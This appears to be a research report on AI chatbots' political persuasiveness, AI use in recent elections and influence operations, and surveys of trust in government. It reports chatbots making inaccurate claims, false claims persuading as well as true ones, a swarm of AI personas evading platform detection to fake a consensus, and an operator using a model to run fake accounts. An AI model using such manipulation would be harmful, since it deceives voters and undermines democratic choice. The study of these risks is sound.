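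Telling a model to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no advantage overall. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side rather than average agreement. GPT-5 raised that share by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11 with the instruction to use facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17 points to 20, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

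The researchers then had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, while citing sources and numbers made no difference. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded.

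### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign videos. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people online and asked some of them whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that American states charge their own residents. A video lasting 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is less reliable, because the video failed to play and the researchers adapted a result from an earlier experiment.

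The chatbot had more opportunity to persuade than a short advertisement does, since the typical conversation had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a conversation is more persuasive overall, but not that it is more persuasive per minute of a voter's time.

In a second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same for both issues. On the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are more precise, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7.

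### Voters in real elections

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about university fees. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 American election. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then had them talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two.

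The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The health website The Doctor Will See You Now reports a shift of 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. These shifts may have changed few votes, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a preference scale will still vote the same way. But a small shift among undecided voters could matter in a close election.

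Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and another in Massachusetts about a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The Massachusetts effects reached double digits, presumably because voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump. Russians in 1999 similarly knew little about the new party that lost votes where people could watch NTV.

In all these elections, discussing policy worked better than discussing a candidate's personality. When the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*). Chen and colleagues caution that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general, so the loss of facts may not fully explain the drop.

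Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model tested. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have different amounts of information about the two sides. Models may also repeat errors from political arguments in their training data, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

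Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them wary and led others to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### Chatbots and expert persuaders

A chatbot could be more persuasive than a campaign video but less persuasive than a skilled campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. This table shows how far each group moved opinions on the 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

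| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their old conversations had changed somebody's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which may have been due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

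That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

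This experiment gives better evidence than the *Science* experiments that claims matter, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. But they reduced its words, speed and claims together, so they cannot be sure which mattered most. The AI's advantage may also be smaller in practice, because a real campaign worker could paste in paragraphs prepared in advance, which the experiment didn't allow.

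People were bad at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought the persuader had lied, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. If the only goal is to persuade, there is therefore little reason to check the facts.

Another experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21p, about three times the canvassers' 7p. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 2p to 12p, so the ratio is uncertain, but the AI clearly did better. The canvassers were probably more used to talking than typing.

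### How long the effects last

Much of the change in opinion fades within a month. By then, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Science* experiments, and about a third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' study.

Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the expert study rate the same political statements again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

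Some of the effect lasted for months, so people probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that talked to voters once in the spring would have little effect on them by the autumn. It would have to reach them close to the election or talk to them repeatedly, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Changing minds and moving people to act

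In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both the views and the actions of 14,779 British adults, because people can agree with a cause without acting on it. A chatbot asked each person to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

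In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about something else. In the second, which used new persuasive strategies, it raised the share by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. People also gave 8p more on average to the organisation behind the petition. The evidence on effort was less convincing. Participants could raise more money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the conversation led them to click only two or three more times. That difference was no longer statistically significant when one petition about child poverty was excluded.

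The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. But giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised them by 23.7 points. It let the chatbot combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when and how they would act, or starting with a small request and building up to a larger one.

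Opinions changed most among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased most among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. They checked that the pattern was not simply due to supporters already being near the top of the agreement scale. They suggest that changing minds and mobilising people who already agree are different tasks, which may need different techniques.

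Someone trying to gather a crowd may therefore gain more by talking to sympathisers than by arguing with opponents. Both governments and their opponents could use chatbots this way, to fill rallies or organise protests. That would give China's rulers a reason to want models to refuse requests to organise people, as the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' tests often did. However, the experiments do not show that a chatbot could persuade anyone to risk prison, because signing a petition from home in Britain takes a minute and carries no danger.

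### From a paid survey to a campaign

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most of the studies paid them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Because participants were recruited to receive the message, the experiments measure the second step. Suppose an advertisement reaches a million people and changes the minds of 0.5% of them, while a chatbot changes the minds of 5% of the people who talk to it, but only 20,000 do. The advertisement persuades 5,000 people and the chatbot 1,000. Evidence from elections is needed to estimate how many voters would talk politics with a campaign's chatbot.

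In the expert study, the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it is hard to get people's attention for that long outside a paid survey. They also point out that the human persuaders were talking to strangers, so the AI may not be more persuasive than friends or relatives. But many people already ask chatbots about politics, and a company that wanted to influence them would not have to attract their attention first.

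Most participants lived in Britain or the United States, and none of these experiments took place in an autocracy. People in an autocracy might distrust a chatbot they associated with the government, or might think it dangerous to disagree and so claim to have been persuaded. The studies measured views about policies and candidates, not trust in government.

### Whether persuasive AI favours the powerful

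If chatbots persuade better than people, political influence could depend more on access to AI. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways this could concentrate power. Parties, companies and governments with the most money could use better systems or use them more widely. The companies that build the systems could also decide which arguments their models will make, which would give them influence even if every campaign had equal access.

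The experiments suggest that money would give a campaign only a modest advantage in how persuasive its chatbot is. Making a model much larger adds little persuasiveness, and a small open model became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one from 2024 once a reward model chose its replies. A small charity or an opposition party could use the same method, though training the reward model took data from 56,283 conversations. Money may matter more for reaching voters, particularly because the effects fade and a campaign would have to contact people repeatedly.

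Rival campaigns' chatbots could also cancel each other out. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. If both parties had equally persuasive chatbots and reached equal numbers of the other's supporters, the election result might barely change. None of these experiments had chatbots from both sides talk to the same person about the same issue, so they cannot show whether the second conversation would undo the first.

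Even equal access might not produce equal effects. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, every model was more persuasive when it argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 26 percentage points of its conservative-leaning audience toward the liberal position, but only 12 points of its liberal-leaning audience toward the conservative one. The models may be better at making liberal arguments, or the conservatives who sign up for paid surveys may be easier to persuade. Each person heard only the side they disagreed with, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

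Getting people to act works differently, because each side would mainly mobilise its own supporters. The extra votes might still cancel out, but more people on both sides would sign petitions, give money and perhaps turn up at demonstrations. That could make politics livelier or more volatile, depending on what the chatbots asked people to do.

The two sides' efforts can't cancel out if only one side is allowed to use the technology. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models agreed to argue for the assigned position in almost every conversation, so their developers were not blocking either side of these two issues. The Chinese models that refused most requests for political help inside China suggest how that could change. The Nazis gained from radio only after they took over Germany's stations in 1933 and could keep other parties off the air. An opposition party today could run an open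 model on its own computers, but it would still need a way to reach voters that the government didn't control.

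## Evidence from elections and influence operations

A chatbot can be very persuasive in an experiment and still make little difference to an election, because most voters will never talk to it. Suppose that 50 million people vote in an election and 1 million of them have a persuasive conversation with one side's chatbot. If 3% of those people change their vote and 40% of the changes last until election day, the chatbot changes 12,000 votes. The 40% is close to the share of the effect that remained after a month in the persuasion experiments. The 3% is invented, because those experiments mostly measured opinions, not votes.

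Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some can change more than others. This table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Low value | Votes moved | High value | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have the conversation | 50,000 | 600 | 10 million | 120,000 |
| Share who change their vote | 1% | 4,000 | 6% | 24,000 |
| Share of changes that last | 20% | 6,000 | 100% | 30,000 |

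The number of conversations matters most. Persistence can add at most another 18,000 votes, and a campaign could get most of those by talking to people the day before they vote. Few campaigns could persuade 10 million people to chat with them, but the company behind a popular chatbot might already have that audience. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports a survey by the think tank Demos of more than 2,000 British voters, one in five of whom had used an AI service to find out about the May 2026 local elections. The same share of 50 million voters would be 10 million people. Many of them may only have asked where to vote, though, which is very different from a long political argument.

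If all 12,000 people switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, the gap narrows by 24,000 votes, which changes the winner only if the lead was smaller than that, or about 0.05% of the votes. Such close results are rare nationally but less so in the places that decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes in 2020, so 12,000 switches there would have reversed the result, but 12,000 spread across the country would not have. The calculation also assumes that only one side has a chatbot. If the other side had an equally persuasive one that reached 900,000 people, the net effect would be 1,200 votes.

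### The case that AI mattered little in 2024

About half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected AI to disrupt them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI did not disrupt the elections, for reasons that were predictable from older research on campaigns.

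Their first reason is that mass persuasion is hard. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects. Attention is also scarce. AI makes it easier to produce a message but not to get people to read it, and most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. A realistic fake posted by a stranger may therefore have less effect than a crude lie from a familiar politician. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said that India's politicians supplied plenty of misinformation without AI.

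The available counts from 2024 support this view. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in about 1% of them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) during the British general election. Meta reported that AI produced less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. According to Government Technology, the Turing Institute also looked at more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in 19.

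These figures probably miss a good deal. Fact-checkers can often recognise a cloned voice, but they cannot easily tell whether an LLM wrote a post, and they do not see private conversations with chatbots. Simon and Altay agree that researchers need much better data, but they argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as large gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument against a huge effect, but a shift of 12,000 votes would not leave such traces.

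Newer research weakens some of Simon and Altay's premises. In 2025 it was fair to say that LLMs were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but in experiments since then, chatbots have been more persuasive than campaign videos, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Simon and Altay also suggested that LLMs may persuade better when the evidence is on their side, but in the experiment with debaters, true claims had little advantage over false ones. AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could approach people on social media and keep a conversation going, which used to take paid staff.

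None of this gives voters more time for politics or more interest in it, so the argument about attention still largely holds. Contrasting AI with politicians' own conduct is less useful than it was, because politicians are now among the main users of AI in campaigns.

### A fake recording, a fake call and an annulled election

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording made with AI spread online, in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-European party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Circumstances besides the use of AI made it more damaging, including a ban on campaigning in the last 48 hours that made it harder to answer. Robert Fico's party won by about five percentage points. The recording could have decided which party came first only if it made roughly one voter in 40 switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's. Simon and Altay think pro-Russian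 feeling and distrust of institutions better explain both Fico's victory and why people were ready to believe the recording.

Calvet-Bademunt recounts that before the January 2024 primary in New Hampshire, up to 20,000 voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote. Automatic dialling, a much older technology, delivered the calls. Biden still won the primary.

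Romania's case had much larger consequences, but AI's role is the least clear. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had shown in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. He declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared funding and the use of digital technology and AI without the transparency that electoral law required.

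The intelligence files that the government released two days before the ruling describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and a user who paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Officials also complained that TikTok had not marked his videos as election material. The files contain little evidence that AI-generated content or chatbots won him votes, though TikTok's recommendation system, which is a form of AI, presumably helped his videos spread, as it does with any popular video. The files also suggested Russian involvement but included little proof, and the Romanian news site Snoop later reported that a mainstream Romanian party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

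Nobody has established how many votes any of this changed. Georgescu finished almost 350,000 votes ahead of the runner-up, so an effect of 12,000 votes would not explain his lead. But only about 2,700 votes separated second place from third, so a much smaller effect could have changed who faced him in the run-off. Simon and Altay say a large effect would produce a surprise in the polls. Romania had such a surprise, but its cause cannot be inferred from the polls alone.

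The annulment itself severely disrupted Romanian politics. The authorities later barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. A covert campaign can help to destabilise a country even if nobody knows whether it changed the result, because courts and governments have to decide how to respond.

### Deepfakes and advertisements in 2025 and 2026

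Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The deception relied mostly on AI, which imitated both Connolly and the national broadcaster's journalists. She denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won with 63% of the vote. A leading candidate can easily correct such a lie, and in a landslide it would have had to fool a very large number of voters to change the result.

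American campaigns used AI much more openly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified at least $19.7 million of spending on advertisements that campaigns had made or altered with AI, about 1% of all advertising spending in congressional and governors' races up to then. By September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the figure at just under $80 million for 164 advertisements. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) put it at $137 million for 220 advertisements a week before the vote, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Only 27% of the advertisements carried a disclaimer.

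The researchers found these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, so they call their totals an undercount. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. The figures are what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, so they measure how widely the advertisements ran but not whether anyone believed them.

KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports a final estimate of at least $187 million, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. The headline is based on the opinions of strategists and analysts, not on a measured effect. Defeats are weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by five without them. Ken Paxton's results in the Texas Senate race also don't show what effect the advertisements had.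 He won the Republican primary, in which an advertisement supporting him used AI to show his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. He then lost the general election, in which his campaign made deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico.

Many of these videos were obvious caricatures, including one with Democrats hiding inside a Trojan horse. But the fact-checker Angie Holan told The Texas Tribune (2026) that some people take even parody literally. In North Carolina, a state senator's campaign ran an advertisement showing his opponent, Jessica Bichler, in physically impossible yoga poses. Jones Walker reports that the advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, yet some of Bichler's supporters asked why she had agreed to be filmed. Their confusion suggests that a label may not stop people believing what they see, although a few anecdotes are not enough to tell how common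 this is.

Foreign groups were also active. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes videos released late in the campaign that attacked Talarico, who later won, and Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. A researcher linked them to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had targeted Kamala Harris in 2024. AI probably generated the supposed confession by a former student of Talarico's, but the Brown video was a fairly low-tech fake that used real photographs and names of former staff. X removed the original posts, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares. This is a tiny audience for a statewide race, unless the videos reached many more people elsewhere.

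### How a swarm could fake a consensus

All these videos try to change what people think of a candidate, but AI might also be used to change what people think *other people* believe. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" of AI agents that keep the same identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while wording their messages differently. The agents adapt to the replies they get, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

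In a hypothetical online group, 40 residents of a town discuss whether the electoral commission is honest, and 30 of them trust it. Someone adds 60 AI accounts, which spend several months chatting about football and the weather. Then the AI accounts start to express doubts about the commission, each for a different reason, and like one another's posts. Now 70 of the 100 accounts seem to distrust it, although no real person has changed their mind. Some of the 30 may start to wonder what they have missed, and the false consensus gains real supporters if they repeat the doubts elsewhere.

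People often have good reason to learn from a majority, because many separate judgments are better evidence than one. The 60 accounts look like 60 separate judgments, but one operator runs them all. Platforms look for accounts that copy one another or post at the same times, and a swarm could avoid both patterns if each account had its own style and schedule.

Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI swarms could spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people accept "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. Kuran's theory of preference falsification suggests that a government could also use a swarm to make its opponents feel alone. Opponents could likewise use one to try to make a small movement look large, although fake accounts cannot add people to a street protest.

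Schroeder and colleagues' argument is a forecast, and they say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed. They also acknowledge that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could reduce. But more accounts would not help if they kept reaching the same small audience. A swarm would have to infiltrate groups that other people already read and remain undetected.

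### What developers and platforms have caught

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct many distinct fake personas. At the third, AI agents adjust the campaign themselves in response to how people react. At the fourth, which the study treats as speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

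Most of the operations that companies have exposed belong on the first two levels. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, says they had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. This was a clever way to get attention, because the operatives used the audience and reputation of real publications. But people still ran the operation, and the number of stories does not show how many readers believed them.

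A case that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 came closer to the third level. A commercial operator had used Anthropic's Claude model to run more than 100 social media personas for several clients. The operator used the model to write comments and also to decide when each account should like, share or ignore other users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic found no post that had gone viral.

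These reports cover only operations that companies detect and choose to disclose, and the most successful operation may be one that nobody has noticed. The reports are good evidence that governments and private firms use AI for influence, but they cannot show that all such operations fail.

The African study is a risk analysis and does not measure any swarm's effects. In the United Nations' Africa region, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, so most would not encounter a swarm directly. But those who are online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape what others hear on the radio or in conversation. The online population a swarm targets can also be small. Earlier research identified 56,505 Malian accounts in a snapshot of Twitter, so 1,000 convincing fake accounts would have increased that number by nearly 2%.

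Models are also worse at many African languages than at English. This makes fake personas easier for local people to recognise, but it also weakens the software that platforms use to find them. The study therefore predicts that people and AI will work together before fully autonomous swarms appear. Local staff would provide language skills and trusted accounts, and AI would produce content in large volumes. In Mali, where the state, armed groups and foreign governments already compete online, several of them might do this at once. Ethiopia's government is better able to organise its own online campaigns, so the technology might mainly strengthen those already in power there.

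### Voters' reactions to AI

Openly using chatbots may hurt political campaigns. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each person named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

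People in both the United States and Britain judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures. On seven-point scales, they rated AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.55 points less acceptable in Britain. They also rated the organisation behind it 0.55 and 0.48 points lower, respectively, and were keener to avoid the campaign in future. An openly persuasive aim also lowered ratings, and it did far more than the use of AI to make people feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat.

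AI made no detectable difference to the sixth measure, willingness to take part. Interest was already fairly low, at 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, perhaps because few people want to discuss an issue they care about with the other side. In the exposure calculation, voters' dislike of AI may therefore not reduce the number of conversations, though it could reduce goodwill toward the campaign. It also gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI where that is legal.

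The participants only read a description, so the experiment can't show how they would behave if a chatbot contacted them. They might also mind less if the chatbot came from their own side.

In the Demos survey, 30% of British voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a candidate or politician before the May 2026 elections. Demos concluded that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds". But people can report only the fakes they recognise, and they may mistake real videos for fakes, so the true share could be higher or lower than 30%. As Lepper describes it, the question also covered any AI-generated image or clip, which would include obvious jokes. The share of voters who were deceived is unknown.

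Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Demos tested several AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found factual errors in more than a third of their answers. Replika invented an expenses scandal, and ChatGPT got the date of the election wrong by more than two months.

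## Surveys, experiments and failed systems that bear on trust in government

AI could lower people's trust in their institutions without changing any election result. If it were already doing so on a large scale, trust should have fallen faster since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The two best-known survey series show no faster decline.

### How much people trust their governments

The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports on a survey of 33 member countries, most of which took part between September and November 2025. People rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. On average, 40% answered 6 or higher, which the OECD calls high or moderately high trust, and 43% answered 4 or lower. In the 29 countries that also took part in 2023, the share with high or moderately high trust rose only slightly, from 40.0% to 40.7%.

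Trust changed much more in some countries. It rose by 22 percentage points in Japan between 2021 and 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell in France, Greece, Chile and Slovakia, and rose in Britain, Korea and Spain. People in all these countries started using chatbots at about the same time, so chatbots are unlikely to be the main reason trust rose in some and fell in others.

The United States did not take part, but American pollsters have asked people since 1958 how often they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The share who answered "just about always" or "most of the time" was 77% in 1964 and 17% in September 2025, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a Pew Research Center report.

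Someone who rates the government 6 out of 10 might also say that it does the right thing only some of the time, so these figures don't show that Americans trust their government less than half as much as people in OECD countries do. Hitlin's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, found that 40% of Americans trusted the government in 2022. Pew's figure for May of that year was 20%.

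Most of the American decline happened long before modern AI. By October 1980, after the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and years of economic trouble, trust had fallen to 25%. It recovered during the 1980s and again in the late 1990s, and reached 60% in one poll in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since 2007 it has never been above 30%. The lowest figure in the series, 10%, was recorded in October 2011. Pew's own polls found 24% in 2021, 20% in 2022, 16% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, with no obvious break when chatbots arrived.

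Trust fell even faster in Greece. The OECD notes that more than half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004 but only 7% did in 2012, during a depression that shrank the economy by a quarter.

AI may still have had some effect. Lower inflation or a popular new government could hide a modest loss of trust, and neither survey compares people who have encountered AI-generated propaganda with people who haven't. But low trust today is not evidence that AI caused it.

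Surveys in autocracies are harder to interpret because people may hide their opinions. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, tested this in China with a list experiment. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. Direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

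### What makes people trust a government

Trust depends largely on who is in office. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government in Washington. By September 2025, under President Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. Bell notes that no earlier poll had found so little trust among Democrats. Overall trust fell by only five points because the rise among Republicans partly offset the fall among Democrats.

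The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that people who voted for a governing party are 26 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than those who didn't. Among people who feel they have a say in what the government does, 69% trust it, compared with 22% of those who feel they don't. Trust is 18 points lower among people who worry about money, and 14 points lower both among people with low education and among those who belong to a group that faces discrimination.

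People who already trust a government are probably more inclined to think it listens to them, so these gaps don't prove that giving people a say would raise trust by 47 points. The OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) adjusts for many other opinions and circumstances, and finds that people who are especially confident that decisions rest on good evidence are 6 points more likely to trust the national government. The next strongest association, 4.2 points, is with confidence that the government balances the interests of present and future generations fairly.

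AI could affect trust through the same routes. A family that loses a benefit because of a score nobody will explain has good reason to feel it has no say. Using AI to answer letters faster might have the opposite effect. The surveys suggest that these are plausible causes of a change in trust, but they don't measure how much AI has contributed.

Surveys also show partisan mistrust spreading to civil servants, who are supposed to serve whichever party wins. In 17 OECD countries, the gap in trust in the civil service between governing-party voters and everyone else grew from 10 points in 2021 to 15 in 2025. Almost all of the change came from people who had not voted for the government. Civil servants who delay or leak an abusive order may find it harder to get public support if half the country already thinks they work for the other side.

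### What people expect from governments' use of AI

In 2025 the OECD also asked people whether government agencies would achieve six good outcomes when they used AI. According to its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% were confident of better-tailored services and 42% of lower costs. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35%), openness about how agencies use AI (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). More than a third were not confident of any of the six.

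People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. In Norway and Iceland most people trust the national government, yet more than 40% expect none of the six good outcomes. Norwegians may trust their government partly because it has not done the things they fear from AI.

The strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technology properly. This suggests that people judge government AI partly by what they already think of the government, which makes it hard to tell from a survey whether AI is changing their trust. The question was also about future use in general, and people might answer differently about a camera that recognises protesters.

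### Fake disasters and fake speeches

*False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a fake AI-generated image of a collapsed bridge, presented as a social media post, lowers trust in government. In June 2023 the researchers recruited 303 people in the United States and 310 in Singapore. The bridge was supposedly in Detroit for US participants and in the west of the country for those in Singapore. Some people saw the image and others saw nothing. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

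Americans who saw the collapse gave an average answer of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for those who didn't. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no difference in Singapore. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Americans are more willing to blame their government because their media are more polarised, whereas Singapore's are closer to the state.

The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the reported figures imply that a gap this large between the two countries' results would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The American result may also have little to do with AI. The comparison group saw nothing, and a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge, or a false sentence about one, might have lowered trust just as much. Everyone answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last once people learned that the bridge hadn't collapsed.

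Another experiment suggests that deepfakes can do harm even when people recognise them as fake. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) describes how Michael Hameleers and his colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

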